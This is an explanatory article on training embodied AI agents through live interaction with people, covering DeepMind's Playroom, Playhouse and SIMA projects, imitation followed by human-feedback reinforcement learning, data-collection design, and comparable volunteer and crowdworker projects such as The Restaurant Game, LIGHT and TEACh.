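# Training embodied AI agents through live interaction with people: methods, human hours and generalization

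## What it means to train an agent through interaction with people

An embodied agent is an AI system that sees a physical or virtual world from a position inside it and acts there through a body or avatar. One way to train such an agent is to have people interact with it, and with each other, inside the same virtual world. They give instructions, ask questions, judge the results and sometimes step in to correct a mistake, and developers train the agent on the recordings. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran the largest documented project of this kind between 2020 and 2022, first in a virtual room of toys and furniture called the Playroom and later in a house of several rooms called the Playhouse. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports a total of more than 25 years of real-time interaction. The company's SIMA agents of 2024 and 2025 extended the approach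 to commercial video games.

A person might type "take the white robot and place it on the bed" to an agent in the Playroom. This request comes from an episode, or recorded session, in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the first paper from DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group. Whoever makes the request is the setter, and the agent that has to carry it out is the solver.

The agent sees the room as a colour image of 96 by 72 pixels and receives typed words from a vocabulary of about 550, with a placeholder for any rarer word. It isn't given a list of the objects in the room or their positions, but an outline appears around an object once the avatar can grasp it. The agent acts 15 times a second, using mouse movements to turn its gaze, key presses to move around, and a grab or release to handle objects. It can also type words. Human solvers needed 28 seconds on average to finish a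 task, which is about 420 consecutive decisions at the agent's rate, most of them to do nothing. To move a toy robot to a bed, for example, the agent has to turn until the robot comes into view, tell it apart from the other toys, walk over, pick it up, find the bed and let go in the right place.

The arrangement has changed little since. The agent in *SIMA 2* (2025) receives sharper images and can use 96 keys, but it still works from the picture on the screen, acts through a keyboard and mouse, and has no access to the game's internal data.

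### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

It is easy to score whether the white robot is on the bed, because the game engine tracks where every object is and a programmer can write a check for it. If the instruction says "near" instead of "on", the check becomes a matter of opinion, because someone has to decide how many centimetres count as near and whether the answer depends on the object being a pencil or a sofa. DeepMind gives the example of a request to put a ball "close to" a box. The ball is closest when it is inside the box, but the speaker probably wants it beside the box. DeepMind's *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) explains that even "lift" is hard to check, because someone has to decide how high an object must rise to count as lifted and whether that height should vary with the object.

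People resolve most of this without noticing. In one recorded episode, a setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver found a blue keyboard there and lifted it, and the episode counted as a success. A program that had recorded the aeroplane as the target would have marked the episode as a failure. The 2020 recordings alone contain more than 320,000 distinct setter utterances, too many to write a check for each.

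Human judges are also imperfect. When several raters scored the same episode of a human solver, individual verdicts matched the majority about 88% of the time. The researchers did not try to separate disagreements over the meaning of words such as "near" from those caused by inattention.

DeepMind wrote automatic checks for six simple kinds of task, including going to an object, lifting it and naming its colour. People who attempted these tasks scored well but not perfectly, partly because their sense of when a task was finished differed from the programmed one. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that DeepMind agents trained to maximise the automatic scores performed well on the scripted tasks but poorly on requests that people had made up.

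A success rate, the share of requests that an agent fulfils, can therefore be based on the judgment of a person interacting with the agent live, on ratings by people who watch a video afterwards, or on a scripted check. DeepMind trained SIMA 2 partly on tasks that a program can verify, such as those that make a particular text appear on the game's screen. The developers could select those tasks with the check in mind, but a person making requests live won't choose them to suit a script.

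### Why the recordings had to come from people

Language models learned from text that people had already put online. Text suits this purpose because it records the writer's actions, word by word, completely and in order, so a model can practise predicting each word from those before it. A video of somebody playing a game shows the results of the player's actions, but it usually doesn't show which keys the player pressed or include any request the player was trying to satisfy. The Interactive Agents Group made the comparison with text in 2020 and again in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), and concluded that researchers in its field had to assemble their data from scratch.

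Missing key presses are now less of an obstacle to using recorded gameplay, because developers can recover some of them. OpenAI's VPT project, which *Pixels to Keys* (2026) takes as a point of reference, trained a network on 1,962 hours of Minecraft play with known inputs, then used it to infer the inputs behind 70,000 hours of web video. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used videos in which players display a live picture of their game controller in a corner of the screen, and read the buttons off that picture to recover the actions in 40,000 hours of play across more than 1,000 games.

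However, they collected recordings of solitary play. The NitroGen agent cannot follow language instructions because its designers removed the language input and left instruction-following to later training. In *PLAICraft*, He, Weilbach and colleagues (2025) wanted recordings of people who talk while they act together, and found existing collections inadequate. They set up a Minecraft server, recorded more than 13,300 hours of volunteers' speech, screens, mouse movements and key presses, and selected 5,525 hours for release.

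The order of words and actions matters too. Some of the players who supplied data for SIMA 2 described their own recordings afterwards, so their words did not cause the actions. DeepMind therefore also paired players, with a setter giving each instruction before a solver acted on it. Human-collected play made up most of SIMA 2's training data by volume.

### Copying first, feedback second

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next based on what it has observed. In these projects, the policy is a neural network. Given all the images and words up to time *t*, written *o*≤*t*, the policy π(*a*ₜ | *o*≤*t*) assigns a probability to each action *a*ₜ that the agent could take at that moment. Training adjusts the network to change these probabilities, and the methods differ in which actions they make more likely.

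Behavioural cloning trains an agent to imitate what people did. Developers feed the network the images and words that a human solver received, and adjust it so that the solver's next action becomes more probable. The agent does not have to act while it learns this way. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a score, called the reward, for the outcome. Training then makes the actions that led to high scores more probable. The difficulty is supplying enough rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to score directly. They trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict human judgments and used its predictions as the reward.

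DeepMind combined these methods in four stages. First, people play setter and solver with one another, and the agent learns to copy the solvers. People then give instructions to that agent, and raters review the recordings and mark where it moved towards or away from the goal. In the third stage, a reward model learns to predict the raters' marks. In the fourth, the agent practises, and reinforcement learning raises the scores that the reward model gives it. The last three stages then repeat with the improved agent. DeepMind tried two rounds on requests to build towers. The agent that had only copied people succeeded 28% of the time, the agent after one round 57%, and the agent after two rounds 72%, compared with 61% for human players.

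### Why not start with feedback?

The first stage takes a lot of human time, since every recording needs two people. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* argues against replacing it with reinforcement learning on an untrained agent, with one person saying yes or no to each attempt, because successes would be too rare. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each try, a judge can expect to watch 1/*p* tries to see the first success. If, for illustration, *p* were one in 1,000 and each try took the 28 seconds that human solvers needed, the judge would watch for almost eight hours to give a single "yes". The paper puts the real probability for an untrained agent in the Playroom close to zero.

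The long run of "no" verdicts before that point teaches the agent next to nothing. The information that a yes-or-no verdict can carry about the agent's behaviour is at most the entropy of the verdict, a measure of how unpredictable it is:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This comes to about 0.011 bits per verdict at *p* = 0.001 and 0.72 bits at *p* = 0.2, more than 60 times as much for the same human effort. A *p* of 0.2 is realistic, because the group's simplest agent, trained only with behavioural cloning, satisfied raters in about 20% of episodes.

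There is a deeper version of the problem, which the group took from reinforcement learning theory under the name of the performance difference lemma. Let π\* be an expert's policy and π the agent's, let *V* be the average reward that each collects, and let *Q*^π(*s*, *a*) be the value that the agent obtains if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. Then

*V*^π\* − *V*^π = Σₛ π\*(*s*) Σₐ [π\*(*a* | *s*) − π(*a* | *s*)] *Q*^π(*s*, *a*)

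The first factor, π\*(*s*), is how often the *expert* finds itself in situation *s*. The agent's shortfall therefore depends on what it would do in situations that a competent player reaches, such as standing at the bed with the white robot in hand. An untrained agent almost never gets there, so it receives no feedback on whether to let go. It would have to reach such situations often to learn what to do in them, which would require already being good at the task. Copying the expert avoids this problem, because the bracketed difference is zero when the agent's policy matches the expert's action by action.

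An experiment in the Playroom supports this on a small scale. The task was to put a named object on the bed, and the training data included 40,498 successful human episodes. One agent was trained by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards from a network that scored how closely the agent's behaviour resembled the human recordings. The agent never improved on its random starting point. An agent trained with both the same kind of reward and behavioural cloning learned the task reasonably well.

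The best reason for doubt comes from Christiano and colleagues, whose simulated robots learned from human feedback without demonstrations. One learned a backflip from about an hour of feedback. Judges compared two short clips and chose the better one, so they could guide a robot before it had succeeded, since one failure can be better than another. The Interactive Agents Group granted that comparisons could help an untrained agent start improving, but expected progress to stall early and the number of judgments needed to grow steeply. That seems right for this setting, because two clips of an avatar bumping into a wall hardly differ as attempts to fetch the white robot, while a robot that flails a little higher is visibly closer to a backflip. However, the bed experiment did not use human comparisons, so it did not test this prediction.

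Research on language models has since run into the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a training run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. The algorithm learned from differences between attempts at the same task, but every attempt failed, so it had nothing to learn from. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a path-finding puzzle that it never solved by chance. Ordinary reinforcement learning and three more elaborate methods all failed, although all four worked on an easier version that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

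They also got the model to learn the hard puzzles without any copying, by mixing in puzzles of intermediate difficulty. Two other sets of easier puzzles did not help. One could try the same approach in the Playroom, starting with requests like "face the bed", but someone would have to devise a series of increasingly difficult tasks and judge the agent's attempts at each level.

Theory suggests that learning from feedback alone is computationally demanding rather than impossible. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studied a simplified class of language models. It found that when the starting model rarely produces good answers, a sufficiently clever algorithm can still keep the number of judgments modest, but the amount of computation has to grow with the rarity of good answers. DeepMind's group likewise called feedback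 from scratch prohibitively inefficient, though not impossible, which is reason enough to train the agent to copy people first. Copying provides a behavioural prior, which is rough but human-like behaviour that succeeds often enough for people's verdicts to differ from one attempt to the next.

A method that begins with copying needs a large stock of human behaviour to copy, and then more human time for every round of judgment. The first question is therefore how many hours people spent on these projects and how much each further batch of hours improved the agents. The second is how far the agents' abilities extended beyond the words, objects and worlds in their training data. The third is whether developers could give an artificial learner the amount and kind of interaction that a child receives. This question comes from a comparison the Interactive Agents Group made in 2020 between its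 roughly two years of recordings and the period of childhood in which people become fluent speakers, which it noted were similar in length when crudely measured in hours.

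## How interactions between people are staged and recorded

DeepMind's agents learned to copy people from short, tightly organised sessions between paid contractors. The company called each exchange a language game, a term inspired by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. One contractor, the setter, receives a general prompt and turns it into a specific request for the other, the solver. In an example from *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, the setter reads "Ask the other player to bring you something" and writes "Hand me the red object from the shelf."

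### One episode in the Playroom

Each Playroom episode begins with a new room, generated by a program that *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes in detail. The room is always L-shaped, so a player standing in one arm cannot see all of the other. Its two longest walls measure 6 to 10 metres. The program puts up to eight shelves on the walls and two to four pieces of furniture against them, then scatters 4 to 12 small objects over the floor and the furniture. It chooses these from a set of 23, including a teddy, a hairdryer and a toy rocket, and varies their colour and size at random.

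Two players enter the room, and each sees it from their own avatar's position. Only one player, the setter, sees a text prompt, such as "Ask the other player to lift something." This is one of 24 base prompts according to the paper's main text, but the appendix breaks the episodes down into 18. In many episodes the prompt comes with one of ten modifiers, such as "Try to refer to objects by colour." The designers found that modifiers made the setters' language more varied and encouraged them to mention colours and positions as well as names.

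The prompt doesn't mention a specific object, so the setter has to walk around and see what the room contains before typing a request into a chat box. This takes 26 seconds on average. The solver, who has not seen the prompt, reads the request and acts on it while the setter watches. The setter presses a key to end the episode once satisfied, or if the solver clearly won't succeed, for example after an obvious mistake. Otherwise, a timer ends the episode after two minutes. Episodes last 55 seconds on average, and then the next room appears.

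At the start of a recording session, DeepMind randomly divided the participants into two groups and seated the groups apart. Partners did not know who they were playing with and could not see each other's screens or talk outside the game. They swapped roles every 30 minutes and changed partners every hour. The solver therefore learned about the task only through the screen and the chat box, the same channels through which an agent receives images and instructions.

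### Why setters worked from prompts

DeepMind let people do whatever they liked in a small fraction of the 2020 recordings. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* explains why the team did not rely on this free play. People who enter a virtual house already know what a chair is, so they rarely practise naming objects or telling colours apart. An agent that copies them therefore gets few examples of these simple skills, even though all its other skills depend on them. The team also expected players to settle into a few favourite activities, and worried that unsupervised play would introduce undesirable biases into the data.

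Setters seem to have had such habits even when they worked from prompts. DeepMind attached a modifier to the prompt "Ask the other player to go somewhere" that forbids the words "bed", "door" and "window", presumably because setters kept choosing those three landmarks.

Researchers used prompts to control which skills appear in the data and how often, and left the details and wording to the setters. To write every instruction themselves, they would have had to foresee the full range of requests people might make, including those whose meaning depends on the situation, which the team considered impossible. The researchers used their control heavily in the Playroom. Questions about colour make up roughly 78,500 of the 610,608 episodes, or 13%, while the prompt that let setters choose any activity accounts for 14,582, or 2.4%.

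The argument for prompts is plausible, but the 2021 paper does not test it by comparing agents trained on prompted episodes with agents trained on free play. The Minecraft recordings of He and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that free play in a rich enough world need not narrow to a few activities. Their players received no tasks, and their activities ranged from breaking blocks of dirt to defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss.

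Keeping players in contact with one another took more effort. He and colleagues used a language model to rate how much and how well players socialised, and rewarded the sociable ones with extra time to play alone. In one session they chart in detail, the player interacts with others for about 20 minutes and then does only solo activities. For a project that needs recordings of people making requests of each other, the difficulty of keeping players in contact is a better reason to assign roles than the worry about favourite activities.

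### From one room to a house

DeepMind made the 2021 recordings in the Playhouse, a random arrangement of adjoining rooms such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. A setter could now ask for something out of sight in another room. Episodes lasted five minutes and contained about four requests on average, so one request could build on another.

*Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) shows an episode of this kind. The setter asks the solver to put a television on a ledge beside an orange pot, then to place two chairs facing the television, and then to come and watch for a while. The setter then asks what is on the screen, and the solver replies, "Trees and pond." The invitation to watch makes sense only because the solver has already set up the television and chairs.

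Some Playhouse episodes had no specific prompt. In one of these free-form episodes, the setter told the solver to use any object to hit a tennis ball off a stool so that it would roll near the clock. Abramson and colleagues say that setters had free choice in such episodes, but according to the technical paper, participants were supposed to make requests they judged similar to the prompted ones and to watch for ethical concerns.

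The list of prompts also changed. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it has 15 kinds of instruction and 10 kinds of question, including whether one object is larger than another and whether two things have the same colour.

### What people wrote

The two datasets differ in scale and in how much the solvers wrote:

| | Playroom (2020) | Playhouse (2021) |
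|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 610,608 | 310,075 |
| Length of an episode | up to 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Requests per episode | about 1 | 3.98 |
| Distinct setter utterances | 320,144 | 778,808 |
| Average words per setter utterance | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Average words per solver utterance | 4.1 | 2.1 |

The Playhouse has about 1.2 million requests (episodes multiplied by requests per episode). It has roughly 63 distinct wordings for every 100 requests, compared with about 52 in the Playroom.

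*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* treats each of its 320,144 distinct utterances as a separate task, which is only roughly accurate. Two requests for the same thing in different words count as two tasks, although the solver has to do the same thing for both. "Where is the bed?" counts only once however often setters ask it, even though the answer changes with every new house.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents* reproduces 162 requests that people made to agents, exactly as they typed them. Many identify an object by what it does instead of naming it, such as "2 water swimming objects" or "Place the object which is used to dry next to sitting object." Someone asks the agent to "Eat two fruits which are in pantry room", although the avatar cannot eat. The list also has many typing errors, such as "Hift" for "Lift" and "wardrode" for "wardrobe". A researcher writing scripts probably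 wouldn't write requests like these, but an agent that works with the public would have to understand them.

In the Playhouse, at least three quarters of the utterances solvers wrote were one or two words long. Most of the questions ask for a colour, a number, a place, or a yes or no, so short replies suit them.

Players also spent much of their time doing nothing. The average "idling proportion" in the Playhouse was 69%, and in a quarter of cases it was 91% or more. The paper does not define this measure, but it is presumably the share of moments when a player takes no action. Some idling is unavoidable because solvers have to wait while setters explore and type. But it is a nuisance for training because an agent that copies these recordings mostly sees examples of standing still. Before training on the Playroom data, DeepMind shortened each run of inactivity to two steps.

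### Recording people in commercial games

The SIMA project recorded people in commercial games and several research environments. One of the games is *Valheim*, in which players gather resources and fight monsters. For *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) collected recordings in two main ways, which *SIMA 2* describes in more detail.

In the single-player method, one person plays freely, usually from the game's normal starting point, and describes the recording afterwards. This free play, which the Playhouse team had avoided, produces varied, natural behaviour.

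In the two-player method, a setter directs a solver live while both see the same view. Abi Raad and colleagues chose the shared view so that these recordings would match the single-player ones. The setter therefore has no body in the game, so some requests that setters could make in the Playroom, such as asking the solver to bring them a cushion or stand behind them, make no sense. The setter also can't explore ahead and bring back information that the solver lacks.

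### Why the order of words and actions matters

Suppose a *Valheim* player sets out to find stone, comes across some raspberries on the way and picks them. Afterwards, the player labels this part of the recording "collect raspberries". The label is accurate, but the player took that route to find stone. An agent trained to copy the recording may learn to respond to "collect raspberries" by wandering towards some rocks.

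If a setter says "collect raspberries" first, the solver looks for raspberries because of the instruction. The recording then shows how a person drops what they were doing and searches for the raspberries.

The difference can be written in the notation of causal inference. Let *o* be what the player has seen so far, *l* the words and *a* the player's next action. An agent that follows instructions needs to know

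P(*a* | *o*, do(*l*))

which is the probability that a person takes action *a* when somebody actually gives them the instruction *l*. Behavioural cloning instead learns P(*a* | *o*, *l*), the probability of the action in recordings that carry the label *l*.

In live recordings these two quantities are nearly the same, because the setter sees the same screen as the solver before choosing the words and can influence the solver only through those words. The two can be very different when the description is added later, because the player's hidden intention affected the actions and the player chose the label after seeing how those actions turned out. Selecting every recording labelled "collect raspberries" therefore picks out occasions when somebody ended up with raspberries, for whatever reason.

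Later descriptions are still useful because they show which actions lead to which results, and they require one person's time instead of two people's. Careful labelling also reduces the problem, since a player can label only the moment of picking the berries and leave out the walk. *SIMA 2* uses both methods but presents live instruction as the more causally correct one.

### Set tasks, filtering and pay

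To record specific skills, DeepMind used what it calls game-tasks. A player starts from a saved point in a game and receives a fixed instruction, such as "Craft a stone axe." The episode ends when the player decides the task is done or when time runs out. Fixed instructions could not cover every kind of request people make, but they ensure that the data contains examples of skills that players might rarely use when playing freely.

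DeepMind also separated inventing tasks from carrying them out. It placed participants at random points in the games, asked them to explore nearby, and had them suggest several tasks a player could do from there. It then discarded any tasks that people could not finish within a time limit and used the rest when training SIMA 2 by reinforcement learning.

Before recording, SIMA 2 participants went through tutorials on each game's controls and on how to write instructions or descriptions. The developers later filtered out recordings they considered low quality, using "various heuristics and score metrics" that the paper does not specify. This makes it hard to know what was removed from the training data. A filter that removes clumsy play, for instance, might also remove examples of people noticing a mistake and recovering from it.

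The developers then cut most of the recordings into "spans", each containing a single instruction and the accompanying images and actions. The first SIMA agent concentrated on instructions that take less than about 10 seconds, whereas instructions in the Playhouse took 39 seconds on average. Dividing the television episode this way would make the invitation to come and watch a separate example, without the requests that led up to it.

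DeepMind has disclosed little about the people who did this work. It recruited the Playroom participants through Google's internal labelling platform, which hires contractors. It paid them a fixed hourly rate, so setters had no financial reason to choose easy requests. The SIMA participants were also Google contractors. Participants in both projects received or signed consent forms, and an ethics committee reviewed the first SIMA project's procedures, including its rates of pay. The papers do not include those rates, and DeepMind gives the number of people in the Playroom and Playhouse work only as "hundreds".

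### What the format leaves out

Under the Playroom's rules, partners are anonymous and change every hour, which prevents people from getting to know one another. A pair could still play several dozen episodes in that hour and develop a private shorthand, but each episode takes place in a new room and is recorded separately. Nothing in these recordings would train an agent to remember what a particular person likes or where that person left something the day before.

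He and colleagues recorded the kind of history that strangers who share a room for two minutes cannot develop. Their Minecraft world had run for two years without a reset, and players kept their possessions between sessions. About ten people spent a year building a shared base. Players formed teams and were more cautious with members of other teams. A few stole from other players or destroyed their property.

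The format also leaves little room for teaching. Both players are competent adults, so the setter seldom has anything to explain. When the solver makes an obvious mistake in the Playroom, the setter is instructed to end the episode, whereas a parent would show a child what to do. Raters of the 2020 recordings considered only the solver's first reply, so a solver who corrected a wrong answer still failed. The later rating rules were more lenient and gave credit for a relevant question such as "The white or the red one?"

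Disagreement is missing because the solver's role never calls for refusing, bargaining or suggesting a better idea. An agent that copies solvers gets many examples of compliance and very few of people working out what to do when they want different things.

DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* divides interactions into four types (answering questions, following instructions, play and dialogue) and deals only with the first two. The free-form requests of 2021 included some play, such as the evening in front of the television. There is less evidence of dialogue. The average solver utterance was shorter in the later dataset, even though the time limit had risen from two minutes to five. A different mix of questions could also explain the shorter utterances.

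The SIMA project had the same shortage. *SIMA 2* notes that human gameplay does not directly contain the dialogue or reasoning that the developers wanted the agent to produce while it acted. They therefore selected a relatively small number of good recordings and had Gemini, Google's language model, write the missing dialogue.

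## Other sources of human partners: crowdworkers, volunteers and players

DeepMind paid the people in its recordings by the hour and gave most of them prompts to follow. Other researchers have found human partners among volunteers, gamers and crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs through online platforms. Volunteers and gamers can cost far less, but they take part for their own enjoyment, which affects what they do in the game and how long they stay.

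### Volunteers in a virtual restaurant

*The Restaurant Game* (Orkin and Roy, 2007) describes a free online game that paired strangers as a waitress and a customer. The waitress had to earn money and the customer had to have dinner. Players could type whatever they liked and pick up, sit on or bite almost anything in the restaurant. The software logged their words and actions.

The researchers, at the MIT Media Lab, publicised the game with blog posts, emails and flyers. Instead of paying players, they promised each one a designer's credit on a future game made from the recordings. They also asked players to guess what their partner was like in real life, and encouraged players to return by showing them the profiles that strangers had built up of them. The researchers estimated that about 7% of the people who read about the project online completed a game.

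Orkin's doctoral thesis, *Collective Artificial Intelligence* (2013), gives the final count as 10,027 games by 6,649 people. Games lasted just under 11 minutes on average, for a total of about 1,800 clock hours, or 3,600 person-hours. Another 9,316 people, more than half of the volunteers, logged in but contributed nothing because the game needed two strangers online at the same moment and they never found a partner.

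About three quarters of the players behaved much as people do in a real restaurant. The rest did things like stacking cherry cheesecakes into a staircase and climbing onto the roof. Orkin wanted some of this odd behaviour because a character that meets the public needs examples of how to respond to it. A scriptwriter would probably have ignored the decorative bowl of fruit in the kitchen, but waitresses who picked it up put it on a table 63% of the time, and the recordings contain 37 conversations from such moments.

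Deliberate disruption was less useful. Members of one web forum worked out how to run their own servers, so for a while some of the data went to Sweden instead of MIT. They also added guns and naked customers. Orkin threw away the data from other periods, when most visitors to the project's download page came from 4chan, an anonymous message board.

### What the restaurant recordings produced

Orkin and Roy first trained a statistical model to estimate how likely each action or word was, given the few before it. Its estimates of how typical each game was had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings on 300 games not used in training, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The model flagged as unusual a customer who walked out with the cash register, but it missed a pair who filled the restaurant with pie and beer, because ordering another pie is normal given only the last few actions.

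Orkin then built an AI waitress that worked by retrieval. The program searched for recorded games that resembled the current one and proposed what the waitress had done next. Checks rejected proposals that made no sense, such as serving pie to somebody who had ordered steak. For these checks to work, people had to mark which events in the recordings depended on which others. *Defense Abridged* (2013), Orkin's own summary of the thesis, reports that seven hired annotators spent 415 person-hours labelling 1,000 games, at a cost of about $3,000. This is longer than it takes to play 1,000 games of average length, which is about 360 person-hours.

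The program interpreted what customers said to the waitress fairly well. They found a line on screen with the meaning they intended 29% more often than when it relied on speech recognition alone. This result does not measure how well the waitress served dinner.

Orkin also tried to repeat the project with *Improviso*, in which players improvise scenes for a science-fiction film. It had explosions, won an award and got good press, but recorded only 877 games. Orkin suspected that free browser games had drawn players away. Many players also didn't know what a government agent should say to an alien, a much less familiar situation than ordering dinner.

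### Players who talk to the agent

Orkin considered giving waiting players an AI partner, but noted that he needed the players' data to build one. Facebook's researchers avoided this problem in LIGHT, a text-only fantasy adventure game, by paying for the first batch of data. *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (2019) introduced the game with 663 locations and about 11,000 episodes in which crowdworkers played characters who talked, acted and showed emotions.

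In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on the crowdworkers' dialogue and released it in a free game. The player and the agent each receive a character and take six turns speaking. Another model awards the player stars for staying in character, and the totals appear on a leaderboard. The player can then start another conversation or leave.

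LIGHT has no images and no avatar to steer. The agents in this study only talked, choosing their lines from a list the researchers had checked for offensive language. The study therefore offers little evidence about how to train an agent to move, but useful evidence about what kind of partners players are. When the researchers stopped counting, 13,188 players had taken part in more than 41,000 conversations and written about 231,000 lines. The crowdworker data they used for comparison had about 111,000 lines from 1,052 people.

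The researchers trained new agents on the players' lines, then released those agents to collect more. They assumed that an engaged player replies sensibly even when the agent's last line was a mistake. Models trained on the players' lines picked the right reply 86% of the time, compared with 74% for models trained on the agent's own lines.

In this test, a model sees a conversation and has to pick the line that a person really said next from 20 candidates. Accuracy changed as follows over three rounds:

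| Training data | Crowdworkers' conversations | Crowdworkers' conversations in new locations | Players' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: crowdworkers only | 87.1% | 82.4% | 81.6% |
| Round 2: plus 50,982 lines from players | 87.7% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| Round 3: plus 180,010 more lines from players | 87.7% | 83.5% | 87.6% |

The players' data made the agent much better at predicting players and only slightly better at predicting crowdworkers.

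### What the players' data cost

Facebook paid for advertisements to attract players but did not pay the players themselves. Each line from a player cost about a fifth as much as a line from a crowdworker. With equal amounts of training data, the model trained on players' lines reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for the model trained on crowdworkers' lines. Shuster and colleagues calculated that reaching 80.6% cost more than eight times as much with crowdworkers as with players.

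These figures favour the players somewhat, because the test used players' conversations that the researchers had selected for their high star ratings. The test is right for an agent that will talk to players, but the advantage might be smaller elsewhere. The comparison also leaves out the cost of designing and running the game. Mixing both kinds of data gave the best result, 87.2%.

Another measure was how often players went on to another conversation, which ranged from 68% to 75% depending on the agent. Adding the first batch of player data raised this share by 1.3 percentage points (±0.7), and offering players three ways to continue instead of one raised it by 3.3 points (±1.6). Since the share depends on the game as well as the agent, developers who use it to compare agents have to keep the rest of the game fixed.

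### Builders in Minecraft

Facebook also released an assistant that acts in Minecraft on players' chat instructions, along with tools for recording what happens (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, *CraftAssist*, 2019). The software has no built-in score, so players decide what the assistant should do and whether it did it well. *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (2019) argues that researchers should use the game's regularities to make learning easier, instead of testing whether an agent can discover them for itself.

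The IGLU contests of 2021 and 2022 gave agents a narrower task. An "architect" sees a target structure and explains it to a "builder", who places the blocks and can ask questions. The dataset in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (2022) has 47 completed games with a median length of 59 minutes. They contain 871 utterances, or roughly one every three minutes.

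The organisers simplified the task for the second contest and adapted CraftAssist's code into a recording tool for crowdsourcing platforms. In *IGLU 2022* (2022), the agent joins a half-finished game, receives an instruction and should ask a question if anything is unclear. *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents* (2024) describes the organisers' starting system. One part rewrote the instruction in a simpler, structured form, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, moved around and placed the blocks. The top entry used a single system trained end to end.

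*IDAT* (2024), a later dataset and toolkit from the same line of work, includes a test of whether a model can detect instructions that are too ambiguous to follow.

More recent Minecraft projects start with a language model that already understands instructions. MINDcraft, the platform in *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025), gives the model 47 ready-made commands, so it does not have to learn mouse and keyboard control. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) has a person and a MINDcraft agent build a house together, but notes that the agent cannot handle a request as broad as building a house from given materials. In *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Efficient LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Minecraft* (2025), a player can join a team of agents or direct them by chat, such as by asking one to hunt a pig.

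Developers don't need to record thousands of pairs of people before people can play with these agents. But a chat message directs the agent only at that moment, and it trains the agent only if developers save the exchange and use it later. The volunteers in He and colleagues' Minecraft project supply recordings for training, though they talk to one another and not to an agent.

### Crowdworkers in a simulated home

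*TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021), an Amazon project, paired crowdworkers in a simulated home. The "commander" knows the chore, such as making coffee or preparing breakfast, and can look up where objects are. The "follower" has neither kind of information but is the only one who can handle objects, so the two have to talk. Followers wrote about five messages per session, and the recordings include mistakes that the pair noticed and corrected, which the Playroom's rules discouraged.

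The researchers collected 4,365 sessions for $105,000, or about $24 each. Pairs finished the chore in roughly three quarters of them. Some failed because objects were hard to place or see, and others because the connection dropped or one worker stopped responding. After technical problems ruled out more sessions, 3,047 remained, which brought the cost to about $34 per remaining session.

The researchers then trained an agent to copy the followers. In the hardest test for a follower, the agent read the whole conversation and had to carry out the entire chore, which takes a person well over 100 actions. It succeeded less than 0.5% of the time in rooms missing from its training data and only about 1% of the time in familiar rooms, so the new rooms were not its main problem. It had 1,482 sessions to learn from, far fewer than the Playroom agents had.

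Automating both roles did not help. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reports that a trained follower had a success rate of nearly zero when a simple scripted commander gave it instructions. Padmakumar and colleagues also spent about 150 hours hand-writing rules for both roles. Their scripted pair completed 24% of tasks overall and made coffee about half the time, but never made a sandwich or breakfast.

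Scores have since risen. In *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a plan from the conversation and revise it whenever a step failed. Their system scored 31.2% in the unseen rooms, compared with 8% to 15% for three earlier systems. Without the revisions, it scored 22%.

This result does not show that an agent can learn chores from crowdworkers and then do them in new rooms, because GPT-4o received no training on the TEACh recordings and every room was equally new to it. The simulator also gave the system the identity and position of each object it encountered, whereas the earlier systems had to recognise objects in images. When Farag and colleagues gave one of those earlier systems the same help in the familiar rooms, its score rose from 12% to 17%. Even 31% is low, because the benchmark contains only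 chores that a human pair had completed. *Functional Cache Grafting* (Chun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also uses TEACh, but with its own scenarios, so its results are not comparable.

### How motives affect the data

Players and crowdworkers talked about different things in LIGHT's fantasy world. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers, "hug" 3.7 times as often and "ur" 93 times as often. Crowdworkers talked more about farms, crops and work. Shuster and colleagues concluded that players want excitement, while crowdworkers will calmly discuss last year's harvest or taxes.

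An agent that learns only from players will see few examples of dull tasks. This would be a serious problem for a project like the Playroom, which relied on simple questions about colour. Volunteers are unlikely to ask strangers the colour of a toy tens of thousands of times for fun. Paid participants will do it, and researchers can ask them for more examples of whatever skill is missing.

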